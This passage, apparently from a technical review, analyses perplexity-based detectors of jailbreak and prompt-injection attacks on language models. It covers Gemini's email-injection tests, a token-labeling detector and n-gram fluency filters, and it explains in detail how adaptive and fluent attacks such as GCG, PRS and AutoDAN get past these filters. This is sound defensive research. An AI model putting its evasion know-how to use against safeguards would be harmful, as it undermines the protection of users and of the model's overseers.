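Each of these values is a choice. A defender has to set the window length before knowing how long the next attack will be. Running several window lengths together would catch more attacks, but it would also add the false positives of each.

### Google's test on instructions hidden in email

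*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* applied both kinds of filter to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model retrieves for a user, such as an email. The hidden text in these tests tried to make Gemini send the user's private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. This goal differs from that of a jailbreak, but some of the optimizers leave the same statistical trace.

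Google DeepMind's researchers used three automated attacks. Beam Search produces a suffix of seemingly random tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write natural-language instructions without marked spikes in perplexity. The researchers expected a perplexity filter to help only against Beam Search. They set the filter's threshold using benign emails, to give a chosen false positive rate. This controls false alarms more directly than a threshold taken from harmful requests, as long as future emails resemble the sample.

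On Gemini 1.5, the filters detected most Beam Search attacks with few false positives:

| Filter and test | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average perplexity, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Average perplexity, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Average perplexity, Gemini 1.5 Pro, attacks optimized on Gemma 2 | 90% | 0.56% |
| 20-token windows | 81% | 0% |
| 20-token windows | 90.5% | 0.5% |

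Of the window lengths the researchers tried, 20 tokens gave the best balance between detection and false positives. Jain and colleagues preferred 10 tokens, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues got their worst results with 20. The attack may explain the difference, since the garbled part of the one example printed in the report is about 20 words long, which a 20-token window would fit well.

The benefit of windows is hard to judge from these figures because the report does not link the windowed results to one of the three average-perplexity tests. Windows raised detection from 75% to 81%, with no false positives, if the baseline is the Gemini 1.5 Flash result, but made almost no difference if it is the result for attacks transferred from Gemma 2. The sample may also have been very small, since 17 and 19 detections out of 21 would give rates of 81.0% and 90.5%.

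The low false positive rates apply to email. Code, links and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so according to the report, one threshold or window length may not suit every topic. A threshold that flags 0.5% of ordinary emails could flag far more messages in a programming assistant. Raising the threshold to accommodate code would let through more attacks hidden in prose.

The results on Gemini 2.0 were much worse. The researchers set the perplexity filter's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate and counted an attack as successful if it extracted the data without being flagged. In the table, "unadapted" attacks were optimized without the filter in place, and "adapted" attacks were optimized with it.

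| Attack | Success with no defense | Success with filter, unadapted | Success with filter, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |

The filter made almost no difference to unadapted Beam Search, the one attack it should have stopped. The choice of measure may partly explain this. The Gemini 1.5 figures give the share of attacks detected, whereas these give the success rate of the single best attack text of each kind. A filter could detect most Beam Search texts and still score badly if one effective text stayed below the threshold. The best text's success rate is the more relevant measure when an attacker can reuse one successful text against many users.

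The fall in Actor Critic's success is also unexpected, because its text is readable. Only the best text is counted, so the result can depend on whether the filter happens to flag a few strong candidates. This makes it weak evidence that perplexity can detect natural-language attacks.

Beam Search and TAP succeeded less often when they were optimized with the filter in place, much as GCG had in 2023. The Gemini researchers suspect that the filter gave the optimizer a poor signal without making the model more secure. Their unadapted results support this, because texts optimized on the undefended model got past the same filter and succeeded almost every time. A drop in the success of adaptive attacks can therefore mean that the optimizer worked poorly, and a defender who tested only those attacks would have overestimated the filter.

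## November 2023 to 2025: labelling each token with the help of its neighbours

A windowed filter needs a window length, but defenders don't know in advance how long an attack will be. In November 2023, Hu and colleagues published a detector that infers the length from the prompt. It labels every token as normal or adversarial and adds a penalty wherever the label changes, so neighboring tokens tend to get the same label. As a result, it usually labels a single rare word as normal but labels a long run of improbable tokens as adversarial from start to end.

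In a small test, the detector separated GCG prompts from plain requests without error and located most of the suffix tokens. But the test was easy, and the method cannot flag a suffix made of fairly probable tokens.

Hu and colleagues presented the work at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. The equations below follow the third version of their paper (February 2024), which corrected sign errors in the first.

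### Two possible sources for each token

The detector assumes that every token comes from one of two sources. Normal tokens come from a language model, so their probability is whatever the scoring model assigns them in context. Adversarial tokens come from a uniform random draw over the $N$ printable tokens in the vocabulary. For token $x_i$, the two probabilities are

$$p_{0,i} = p(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad p_{1,i} = \frac{1}{N}.$$

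Neither assumption is literally true, but the uniform draw is a rough model of text chosen without regard to fluency. It also means the defender doesn't have to train a classifier on examples of attacks.

Let the label $c_i$ be 0 for a normal token and 1 for an adversarial one. Given a set of labels, the probability of the whole prompt is the product of the matching $p_{0,i}$ and $p_{1,i}$. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which each normal token contributes its surprisal $s_i$ and each adversarial token contributes $\ln N$:

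$$-\ln p(x \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[(1-c_i)\,s_i + c_i \ln N\big].$$

With 50,000 printable tokens, $\ln N$ is 10.8. A detector that minimized only this sum would label every token above 10.8 nats adversarial and every other token normal. The labels would be patchy, because GCG suffixes contain some tokens that happen to fit their context and ordinary prompts contain some rare words.

### A price for every change of label

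Hu and colleagues therefore add two terms, and the detector looks for the labels that minimize the total:

$$E(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[(1-c_i)\,s_i + c_i \ln N\big] + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

The difference $|c_{i+1}-c_i|$ is 1 where two neighboring labels differ and 0 where they match, so the middle sum counts the label changes, and each change adds $\lambda$ to the total. The last term adds $\mu$ for every adversarial token. A positive $\mu$ makes the detector less likely to label a token adversarial, and a negative $\mu$ makes it more likely.

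The penalty on changes comes from the fused lasso, which Tibshirani, Saunders and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Sparsity and smoothness via the fused lasso* for regression problems whose features have a natural order. It penalizes the absolute size of each coefficient and the difference between successive coefficients, which makes many coefficients zero and tends to make neighbors equal. The detector applies the same idea to labels. Its $\mu$ corresponds to the penalty on size, except that it can be negative.

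Subtracting the cost of labeling everything normal shows when a run of tokens $R$ gets flagged. The net gain from labeling the run adversarial is

$$\sum_{i \in R} (s_i - \ln N - \mu) - k\lambda,$$

where $k$ is the number of label changes the run requires. A run in the middle of a prompt needs two changes, and a run at the very beginning or end needs only one. If the net gain is positive, flagging the run is better than flagging nothing.

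Each token in the run thus counts towards the adversarial label if its surprisal is above $\ln N + \mu$ and against it if its surprisal is below. Since only this sum matters, setting $\mu$ to −1 has the same effect as reducing $N$, the number of printable tokens, from 50,000 to about 18,400.

### Finding the cheapest labels in linear time

A prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible sets of labels, which is over a trillion for 40 tokens. Dynamic programming avoids trying them all. The penalty for labeling the later tokens depends on the earlier labels only through the most recent one, so the detector needs to store just two totals as it moves through the prompt, one for each possible label of the current token.

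Let $a_i(0) = s_i$ and $a_i(1) = \ln N + \mu$ be the costs of giving token $i$ each label, and let $V_i(c)$ be the lowest cost of labeling the first $i$ tokens if token $i$ has label $c$. Then $V_1(c) = a_1(c)$, and for every later token

$$V_i(c) = a_i(c) + \min\big\{V_{i-1}(c),\; V_{i-1}(1-c) + \lambda\big\}.$$

The minimum compares keeping the previous label with switching, which adds $\lambda$. The detector records which option gives the smaller value. After the last token, it takes the smaller of the two totals and follows the recorded choices back to the first token. The work per token is constant, so the running time grows linearly with prompt length. Speech recognition software has long used this procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, to find the most likely sequence of hidden states behind a recording.

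The table shows the calculation for an invented six-token prompt. The penalty for labelling a token adversarial is 9.8, and $\lambda$ is only 5 because the prompt is short.

| Token | Surprisal | Lowest cost if normal | Lowest cost if adversarial | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 9.8 | normal |
| 2 | 14 | 17.0 | 17.8 | normal |
| 3 | 2 | 19.0 | 27.6 | normal |
| 4 | 13 | 32.0 | 33.8 | adversarial |
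| 5 | 9 | 41.0 | 43.6 | adversarial |
| 6 | 14 | 55.0 | 53.4 | adversarial |

At token 4, switching from normal gives the lowest total for the adversarial label, 19 + 5 + 9.8 = 33.8. The adversarial total first falls below the total for labeling everything normal at token 6. Tracing back from there labels the last three tokens adversarial.

Token 2 stays normal at 14 nats, while token 5 gets the adversarial label at only 9 nats because both of its neighbors are improbable. A single-token threshold between 9 and 14 nats would have flagged token 2 and missed token 5. The example also shows that a token's label can depend on the text after it.

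### A garbled suffix, a rare name and a fluent suffix

The default settings are $\lambda = 20$ and $\mu = -1$. With 50,000 printable tokens, a token counts toward the adversarial label if its surprisal is above 10.82 − 1 = 9.82 nats.

Suppose a prompt ends in a garbled suffix of 20 tokens, each with a surprisal of 12 nats. Each token contributes a gain of 12 − 9.82 = 2.18, for a total of about 44. Because the suffix is at the end of the prompt, the label changes only once, which adds a penalty of 20. The net gain is about 24, so the detector flags the suffix.

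A rare name in the middle of an ordinary sentence might have a surprisal of 15 nats. Flagging it would improve the fit by about 5, but the two label changes would add a total penalty of 40, so it keeps the normal label. A token in that position would need a surprisal of nearly 50 nats to be flagged alone, which corresponds to a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

Labelling a fluent suffix that averages 4 nats per token as adversarial loses an average of 5.8 per token, or about 116 over twenty tokens, before any penalty for label changes. The detector will therefore never flag this suffix as a run, whatever $\lambda$ is. Lowering $\mu$ below −6.8 would change that, but any ordinary passage averaging above 4 nats would then count toward the adversarial label too.

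The next table gives the shortest run that the detector flags at the default settings, assuming every token in the run has the same surprisal.

| Surprisal per token | Shortest run at the end | Shortest run in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | never | never |
| 10 | 111 | 222 |
| 11 | 17 | 34 |
| 12 | 10 | 19 |
| 14 | 5 | 10 |

The detector has no fixed window length. Either a few extremely improbable tokens or a longer run of less improbable ones can outweigh the penalty for changing labels. The detector also keeps a run together when it includes some ordinary text. Labeling an ordinary token of 3 nats adversarial adds a penalty of 6.8, so continuing the label across up to five such tokens adds a smaller total penalty than changing it twice.

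With its default settings, the detector needs much stronger evidence than the windowed filter to flag text. It doesn't flag the 10-token web address that scored 7 nats in the earlier example of a false positive, but it also misses the 20-token suffix averaging 8 nats that the windowed filter could pick out of a 500-token prompt. The uniform source gives every token a very low probability, so the detector attributes text to that source only when the text is almost as unpredictable as a random draw from the vocabulary.

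The penalty does not keep a very short benign message from being flagged. If every token in the prompt is improbable, all of them can take the same label, so the penalty for changing labels never applies. A message of three unusual tokens averaging 11 nats would therefore be flagged. Alon and Kamfonas had found their highest benign perplexities in messages of this kind.

### From labels to probabilities

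The cheapest set of labels gives no indication of how close the decision was. Hu and colleagues therefore also give a probabilistic version, which starts from a prior over labels:

$$p(c) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |c_{i+1}-c_i| - \mu \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\Big).$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\lambda = 20$, each additional change of label makes a set of labels about 500 million times less likely under the prior. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the prompt given the labels gives a posterior proportional to $e^{-E(c)}$. The labels with the lowest $E(c)$ are therefore the most probable ones, and the two versions use the same model.

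The probability that token $i$ is adversarial is the total weight of the label sets that mark it as adversarial, divided by the total weight of all label sets:

$$p(c_i = 1 \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{c:\,c_i=1} e^{-E(c)}}{\sum_{c} e^{-E(c)}}.$$

Dynamic programming handles these sums as well. One pass moves forward through the prompt and replaces the minimum in the earlier recursion with a sum:

$$F_i(c) = e^{-a_i(c)}\big[F_{i-1}(c) + e^{-\lambda}F_{i-1}(1-c)\big].$$

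The forward pass starts from $F_1(c) = e^{-a_1(c)}$, and a matching pass moves backward from the last token. Multiplying the two results at a position and normalizing gives the probability for that token. This again takes time proportional to the length of the prompt.

The extra information is most useful at the edge of a suffix. In the example of 20 tokens at 12 nats, suppose the request before the suffix averages 3 nats. The first suffix token then has a 0.89 probability of being adversarial, the next has 0.99, and the last token of the request has 0.001. An operator removing the suffix could see that it was slightly uncertain whether the first token belonged to it. The authors display these probabilities as a heat map over the text.

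The detector can compute the probability that no token in the prompt is adversarial. In this example, it is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$.

These probabilities are not realistic estimates of the chance of an attack. Attacks are rare in real traffic, but with $\mu = 0$ the prior makes an entirely adversarial prompt exactly as likely as an entirely normal one, and with $\mu = -1$ it makes the entirely adversarial one $e^{40}$ times as likely for a prompt of 40 tokens. The evidence from the tokens usually outweighs the prior, so the probabilities can still rank prompts well, but an operator would have to choose a threshold using ordinary traffic.

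The probabilities also give some idea of how surprising the suffixes were. In the paper's three examples, the probability of no adversarial text is below $10^{-18}$. At the default settings, this requires a gain of roughly 60 before subtracting the penalty for a label change. For a suffix of 28 tokens, that corresponds to an average surprisal of about 12 nats per token.

The GCG suffixes in the simulation of Alon and Kamfonas's plot were less surprising, averaging 10.1 nats over 28 tokens. A suffix with that surprisal at every position would gain only about 8 and go undetected. Surprisal varies within real suffixes, so the detector might still flag their most surprising stretch. But the margin for GCG may be smaller than the printed examples suggest.

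### Measuring whether the labels are in the right place

Localization needs its own scores, because a detector can flag the right prompt for the wrong tokens. Hu and colleagues again use precision, recall and F1, but count tokens instead of prompts. A true positive is a suffix token that the detector labels as adversarial.

They also report intersection over union (IoU), which measures the overlap between the flagged tokens and the true suffix. It divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one:

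$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}.$$

For example, suppose a prompt contains a 15-token request followed by a 20-token suffix, and a detector starts flagging two tokens too early and misses the final token. It has 19 true positives, 2 false positives and 1 false negative, which gives a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.95, an F1 of 0.93 and an IoU of 0.86. IoU is always lower than F1 unless both are 0 or both are 1, so an IoU from one paper is not directly comparable to an F1 from another.

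A detector that found the right prompts but flagged every token in them would still score fairly well. On the same 35-token prompt, it would have an F1 of 0.73 and an IoU of 0.57 without distinguishing the optimized tokens from the rest. Token-level F1 scores on short requests are therefore best compared with a baseline of around 0.7.

### A perfect score on 214 prompts

The test set contained 107 GCG prompts and 107 plain requests with no suffix. At the prompt level, precision, recall, F1 and AUROC were all 1, even with the default settings and the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The detector runs that model over the prompt once and needs no fine-tuning.

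Token F1 in this configuration was 0.94, equivalent to an IoU of about 0.89. For a suffix of 20 to 30 tokens, that means roughly three mislabeled tokens per prompt. This would be accurate enough to show an operator where the suffix is, but automatic removal would sometimes leave part of the suffix behind or delete a word of the request.

The researchers also tried eight scoring models, four sizes of GPT-2 and four versions of Llama 2, with settings tuned for each one. Token scores rose, and with the chat versions of Llama 2 they were almost perfect:

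| Scoring model | Output | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat 7B | Cheapest labels | 0.9995 | 0.9972 | 0.9984 | 0.9967 |
| Llama 2 chat 7B | Token probabilities | 0.9995 | 0.9963 | 0.9979 | 0.9958 |
| Llama 2 chat 13B | Either | 0.9991 | 0.9995 | 0.9993 | 0.9986 |

If the suffixes were 20 tokens long, as in Jain and colleagues' tests, the last row amounts to about three mislabeled tokens in the whole test. The authors attribute the improvement to the larger models' better comprehension of text. They still recommend the smallest GPT-2 for practical use because it already classifies every prompt correctly.

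The first version of the paper, from November 2023, is less reliable. Its token scores were weaker and were identical for all eight models. Models of such different sizes, from two families with different vocabularies, are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes on every prompt, so the experiments probably contained an error. In the later version, the scores differ between models.

### Tuned settings and easy negatives

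To choose $\lambda$ and $\mu$ for each model, Hu and colleagues searched a grid of 41 values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 2,000 and 21 values of $\mu$ from −5 to 5, and kept the combination with the highest IoU. They describe no separate data for this search, so they appear to have tuned the settings on the same prompts they used for the final scores.

The tuned token scores are therefore probably too optimistic, because the best of 861 combinations of settings was chosen and scored on the same data. The grid includes the default settings, so the search could hardly have lowered the IoU for the labels that minimize the objective. The bias may be small, since the detector has only two numbers to adjust and can't memorize individual prompts. The perfect prompt-level result doesn't depend on the search.

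It is less clear how well the settings would transfer. The search selected values of $\lambda$ from 6.32 to 20 and of $\mu$ from −2 to 0.5. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, it selected the same $\lambda$ but values of $\mu$ that differed by 2, which shifts the surprisal at which a token starts to look adversarial by 2 nats. Either the exact setting matters little on this test, or two closely related models need quite different ones. An operator would also need labeled attacks to repeat the search.

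The choice of plain requests is a bigger problem. They came from AdvBench, which was released with GCG. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG, an uncensored Vicuna model generated the requests. The researchers wrote 50 examples by hand, then repeatedly showed the model five and asked for ten more.

These requests are about the easiest normal prompts for a surprisal-based detector, because they are short, uniform and generated by a language model, and text from one model tends to be probable under others. Even the average-perplexity filter of Jain and colleagues blocked nearly every GCG prompt with a threshold that passed all such requests. A perfect prompt-level score here therefore doesn't show that token labels are better than simpler filters for deciding which prompts to flag. The demonstrated advantage of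 token labels is that they locate the optimized text within a prompt.

The negatives also contained little of the text that tends to cause false alarms, such as code, web addresses and mathematics. This could also bias the tuning toward a $\lambda$ that is too low for real traffic. A low $\lambda$ helps the detector follow the edges of a suffix closely, but it also makes the detector more likely to flag short improbable passages in benign prompts, and the tuning data contained few of these.

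Even for traffic exactly like these requests, 107 negatives are too few to measure the false positive rate precisely. Finding no false positives among them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.8%. In a stream with 4.2% attacks, a 2.8% false positive rate would make about four in ten flags false. Alon and Kamfonas had nearly 175,000 benign prompts, so they could measure far lower rates.

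Later work suggests that localization scores depend heavily on the test data. *GuardNet* (2025) describes a detector that learns from labeled examples and represents the relationships between tokens as a graph. Its IoU ranged from 59.6% to 83.8% across datasets, compared with 31.6% to 60.3% for the baseline, Dynamic-Attention. All of these scores are below the 0.89 that the smallest GPT-2 reached on GCG suffixes, but the prompts were different, so this is weak evidence about which detector is better. Still, GuardNet's IoU varied by 24 percentage points across datasets, which is a reason not to expect 0.89 on other attacks.

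### What breaks the two assumptions

Hu and colleagues state that the method assumes adversarial tokens have very high perplexity and tend to form contiguous runs. Both assumptions hold for plain GCG suffixes. Hu and colleagues limit their claims to prompts generated by discrete optimization and accept that the detector may need revision if attackers start generating prompts differently.

Fluent attacks break the assumption that adversarial tokens have high perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that the perplexities of prompts from three such attacks, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST, overlap with those of benign prompts. They did not test the token-labeling detector, but its equations indicate that it would label a suffix in that range as normal. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to 4.6 nats per token, less than half of what the default settings require to flag a suffix. The more fluent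 tokens the suffix contains, the more strongly the equations favor the normal label. Alshaalan and Rodrigues instead detect attacks by accumulating smaller rises in entropy over many tokens.

The detector assumes that adversarial tokens are contiguous, which fails if an attack's improbable tokens are few and far apart. Labelling any one of them as adversarial then incurs the penalty for two label changes, as it did for the rare name. The detector was designed to ignore isolated improbable tokens, and it has no information that would distinguish a harmless one from one that an optimizer chose.

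Lowering $\lambda$ would make isolated tokens easier to flag, whether or not they came from an attack. At $\lambda = 0$, neighbors have no influence, and the detector flags each token whose surprisal exceeds a threshold. With the default $\mu$, it would flag the rare name at 15 nats and any other word above 9.8 nats.

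## 2023 to 2025: attacks optimized for fluent text, and rare word pairs

The token-labeling detector can't flag a suffix whose tokens are all fairly probable. From late 2023, researchers built optimizers that aim for such text, and the resulting prompts can have the same average perplexity as ordinary ones. Valentyn Boreiko, Alexander Panfilov and three colleagues tested how well attacks work when they must all pass the same fluency check. The strongest attack's prompts had contained many word pairs that almost never occur in normal text, but the attack lost little of its success when it had to avoid them to pass the check.

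### What the fluent attacks seek

Four attacks appear repeatedly in tests of detectors:

- AutoDAN, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, seeks a suffix that makes a harmful reply more likely and is also easy to read.
- AutoDAN-HGA, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, seeks complete prompts that succeed while keeping perplexity low.
- BEAST seeks a plausible suffix that works and takes very little computation to find.
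- AdvPrompter seeks a small language model that can quickly write natural-looking suffixes for new requests.

The first two are different methods with nearly the same name. Many papers call the second one AutoDAN, including two on defenses, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) and *TERM* (2026). Alshaalan and Rodrigues instead use that name for the method of Zhu and colleagues, and test the other one separately. Detection rates "on AutoDAN" in different papers may therefore refer to different attacks.

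An optimizer limited to fluent text still has many options. Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out that high entropy at a position gives an attacker more plausible tokens to choose from. Suppose 50 tokens are equally probable at each of 20 positions. Each token then has a surprisal of ln 50, or 3.9 nats, and there are about $10^{34}$ possible suffixes, each with a perplexity of 50, which would be unremarkable in a benign prompt. The optimizer needs only one of these suffixes to work.

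Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that the perplexities of three of the four attacks overlap with those of benign prompts. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled prompts from several attacks and removed the 20% with the highest average perplexity. Only 213 GCG prompts remained, compared with 1,038 from AutoDAN. The test included no benign prompts, so it doesn't measure the false positive rate, but any threshold low enough to catch the AutoDAN prompts would also remove nearly all the GCG prompts.

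Filtering by average perplexity can also fail when an attacker adapts GCG to the filter. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) made the word "purple" the only forbidden output. A perplexity threshold stopped every ordinary GCG suffix on three models, but only 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of adaptive attacks.

### Counting pairs in a trillion tokens

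Boreiko and colleagues wanted a measure of fluency that would apply equally to every attack and model. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (ICML 2025), they replaced the neural language model with a table of n-gram counts.

An n-gram model predicts a token from the few tokens immediately before it. Theirs uses only one preceding token, so it needs only the frequency of each pair of adjacent tokens, or bigram. They counted the pairs in about a trillion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. The parts they used contain encyclopedia articles, books, scientific papers, questions and answers, Reddit posts, computer code and general web pages.

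Let $C(a,b)$ be the number of times token $b$ directly followed token $a$, let $C(a)$ be the number of times $a$ occurred, and let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary. The probability of $b$ after $a$ is then

$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b)+1}{C(a)+V}.$$

Without the added 1, a pair that never occurred would have a probability of zero, and any text containing it would have infinite perplexity. Adding 1 to the count of every possible pair avoids this, and the $V$ in the denominator ensures that the probabilities still sum to 1.

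A stretch of $w$ tokens contains $w-1$ pairs. Its perplexity is the geometric mean of their inverse probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=2}^{w} \frac{1}{p(x_i \mid x_{i-1})}\right)^{1/(w-1)}.$$

This is again the exponential of mean surprisal, but with surprisals calculated from counts. The first token has no score of its own because nothing in the window precedes it.

The table shows invented counts from a small collection of text with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, each a single token.

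| Pair | Count of first word | Count of pair | Probability | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cup | 99,000 | 499 | 0.005 | 200 |
| cup of | 1,000 | 799 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| of tea | 49,000 | 249 | 0.005 | 200 |
| of gravel | 49,000 | 0 | 0.00002 | 50,000 |
| cup a | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| a tea | 99,000 | 99 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| tea of | 1,500 | 4 | 0.002 | 500 |

For "a cup of tea", the product of the three inverses is 200 × 2.5 × 200 = 100,000, and its cube root gives a perplexity of about 46. Replacing "tea" with "gravel" raises the perplexity to 292. Shuffling the original words into "cup a tea of" gives a perplexity of 1,000, the same as a model guessing evenly among all 1,000 words.

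Neither "of gravel" nor "cup a" appears in the collection, but the inverse probability of "of gravel" is 25 times higher. "Of" occurs 49,000 times without "gravel" following it, which is strong evidence that the pair is unusual. The absence of "cup a" is weaker evidence because "cup" occurs only 1,000 times.

"A cup of gravel" still has a much lower perplexity than the shuffled words because its other two word pairs are common. A threshold of 500 would pass it and flag the shuffled version.

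### A threshold from natural text

The full-size filter does the same with windows of eight tokens, each containing seven pairs. The window moves one token at a time, so the result doesn't depend on where chunk boundaries fall, as it did with the fixed chunks of the 2023 filter. A prompt passes only if every window has a perplexity below 38,276.

Boreiko and colleagues set that number so that 99.9% of the text they had held out from the counting would pass. The filter also passed 99.9% of a separate collection of instructions. They call this share the true positive rate because they treat natural text as the positive class. It corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.1% in the terms used for other detectors.

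The windowed filter of Jain and colleagues had averaged 8.9%. Much of the difference comes from the threshold, which Boreiko and colleagues calculated from a chosen false positive rate rather than from a set of harmful requests. The separate instructions came from a cleaned version of Alpaca, a dataset written by a language model, so messier messages from real users might raise more alarms.

The threshold of 38,276 is not comparable to the 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas, because GPT-2 predicts each token from everything before it, while the table of counts uses only one preceding token and so predicts much less well. Even so, the threshold is lenient. The researchers split the text with Llama 2's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 entries. Guessing evenly among them would give a perplexity of 32,000, so a window can pass even when the table predicts it less well than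 even guessing would.

In a trillion tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, the average entry occurs about 31 million times. If another token has never followed it, that pair has a surprisal of about 17.3 nats. The threshold corresponds to an average of 10.55 nats per pair, or 73.9 nats over the seven pairs in a window, so one such pair contributes about 23% of the surprisal needed to reach it.

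If a window contains one such pair, the filter flags it only when the other six average more than 9.4 nats, which ordinary pairs rarely do. If it contains four, the other three need to average only 1.6 nats. The filter therefore rarely flags a benign prompt over an isolated new pair, but it usually flags a stretch in which most of the pairs are new.

### Why the score does not depend on a language model

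Most of the filters discussed so far take their probabilities from a neural network. GPT-2 and Vicuna assign different perplexities to the same prompt, so a threshold set for one model may be wrong for the other. Attacks are also hard to compare when papers measure fluency with different models.

The filter uses the same table of counts, and so gives a prompt the same score, whichever model it protects. The table uses Llama 2's tokenizer, and other models may split the same text differently, but the researchers could still run effective attacks against models with other tokenizers.

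Scoring a pair with a table also takes only one lookup and no GPU memory. An operator can see which pairs made a window fail and how often each occurs in the collection. With a neural model, an operator can see that a token was improbable but not why. *Broken-Token* (2025), a later paper on detecting encoded prompts, describes the table as a guardrail that works below the level of the whole prompt, although Boreiko and colleagues built it mainly to compare attacks.

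Boreiko and colleagues give another reason for preferring word-pair counts to a neural model's perplexity. To get past a perplexity filter, an attacker must run the neural model on every candidate text. This slows attacks, so a researcher with limited computing power may find few that succeed. They worry that such a defense would look secure only because testing it takes so much computation. Google DeepMind's researchers had a similar suspicion about their own filter.

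Making attacks require more computation is a reasonable goal against attackers with little computing power, but a faster search could remove the advantage. The amount of computation required is also a poor basis for estimating how many successful prompts exist.

### Five attacks under one limit

The comparison covered five attacks on ten open models. GCG and PRS (prompt with random search) optimize tokens without regard to fluency, and PRS does not need the model's gradients. AutoDAN (here the method of Liu and colleagues) and BEAST are designed to produce fluent text. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request in ordinary language.

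In every attack, the attacker could send one message and could not change the system prompt, the chat format or the beginning of the reply. Each model received Llama 2's safety-focused system prompt. The researchers measured each attack's computation in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) rather than running time, which depends on hardware. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, an earlier workshop version of the study, describes perplexity and total computation as the threat model's two constraints.

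Boreiko and colleagues adapted each attack to the fluency limit in several ways and reported the best version. The table shows average success over the ten models, first for the attacks without the limit and then for the adapted versions under it.

| Attack | Success with no limit | Success under the limit, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 22% | 19% |
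| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The limit hardly affected PAIR and BEAST, whose text is already fairly natural. It affected GCG and PRS more, but these two attacks, which were not originally optimized for fluency, still had the highest average success. PRS came first on every model. GCG did not beat the fluent attacks on every model, since AutoDAN had a higher success rate on Gemma 2 2B (50% to 30%) and Starling 7B (64% to 56%).

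This result is surprising because one might expect a fluency requirement to favor attacks designed for fluency. The perplexity filter catches nearly all GCG and PRS prompts when the optimizer ignores it, but the attacks regain most of their success when the optimizer accounts for it. Defenders therefore can't dismiss high-perplexity attacks as impractical just because they use a filter.

PRS prompts contain human-written text as well as optimized tokens, so the tokens may account for only part of PRS's average success rates. This matters less for the change from 89% to 82%, because PRS used such text in both conditions.

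An adapted prompt counts as a success only if it passes the filter, so the filter detects none of the successful attacks in the right-hand column. But having to pass the filter lowers these attackers' success rates, by 7 percentage points for PRS and 4 for GCG. On all the safety-tuned models, adapted attacks also succeeded less often than the originals for the same amount of computation.

The loss varied by target model. PRS fell from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B. GCG fell from 36% to 24% on Llama 2 7B and from 70% to 60% on Vicuna-13B.

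Boreiko and colleagues argue that the adaptive test by Jain and colleagues, in which GCG lost most of its strength, gave a false sense of security. Their results support that warning, but their filter should be easier to pass than the earlier one because it flags far fewer ordinary prompts and considers only neighboring tokens. They also show that a neural model's perplexity can replace the counts in their threat model, which allows a closer comparison with the earlier test.

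### Pairs that do not occur in ordinary text

Because each part of Dolma has its own counts, Boreiko and colleagues could trace the word pairs in successful attacks to the kind of text they came from. Effective attacks relied on infrequent pairs, some absent from all of Dolma and others rare and specific to particular sources, such as Reddit or code.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion ordered pairs, so a collection of a trillion tokens contains an average of about a thousand occurrences per possible pair. Language uses some pairs constantly and many others never, but a prompt made largely of pairs missing from a collection this large is unlikely to be ordinary writing.

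The researchers examined PRS most closely on two models:

| Target model | Unseen pairs, original | Unseen pairs, adapted | Success, original | Success, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.4% | 0.5% | 82% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6% | 0.9% | 97% | 96% |

In the original attack on Llama 2 7B, more than half of the pairs never occurred in the collection. At that rate, an eight-token window contains nearly four such pairs, which is usually enough to exceed the threshold. Adapting the attack removed almost all of these pairs, and its success rate fell by 19 percentage points.

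Against Llama 3.1 8B, the original attack already used a much more natural mix of pairs. Adapting the attack changed that mix only slightly and barely reduced its success. Ordinary pairs may have been enough to break Llama 3.1, while unseen pairs gave the optimizer an extra advantage against Llama 2, but two models are too few to establish this. The results show that the same attack can leave a strong statistical trace in prompts optimized against one model and a weak trace in those optimized against another. A detector's score against an attack may therefore not hold for prompts optimized on a newer model.

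The 63% figure matters more for detection. On Llama 2 7B, the adapted attack still succeeded on most requests with almost no unseen pairs, so such pairs helped the attack but were not essential. They were largely a by-product of a search that did not penalize them.

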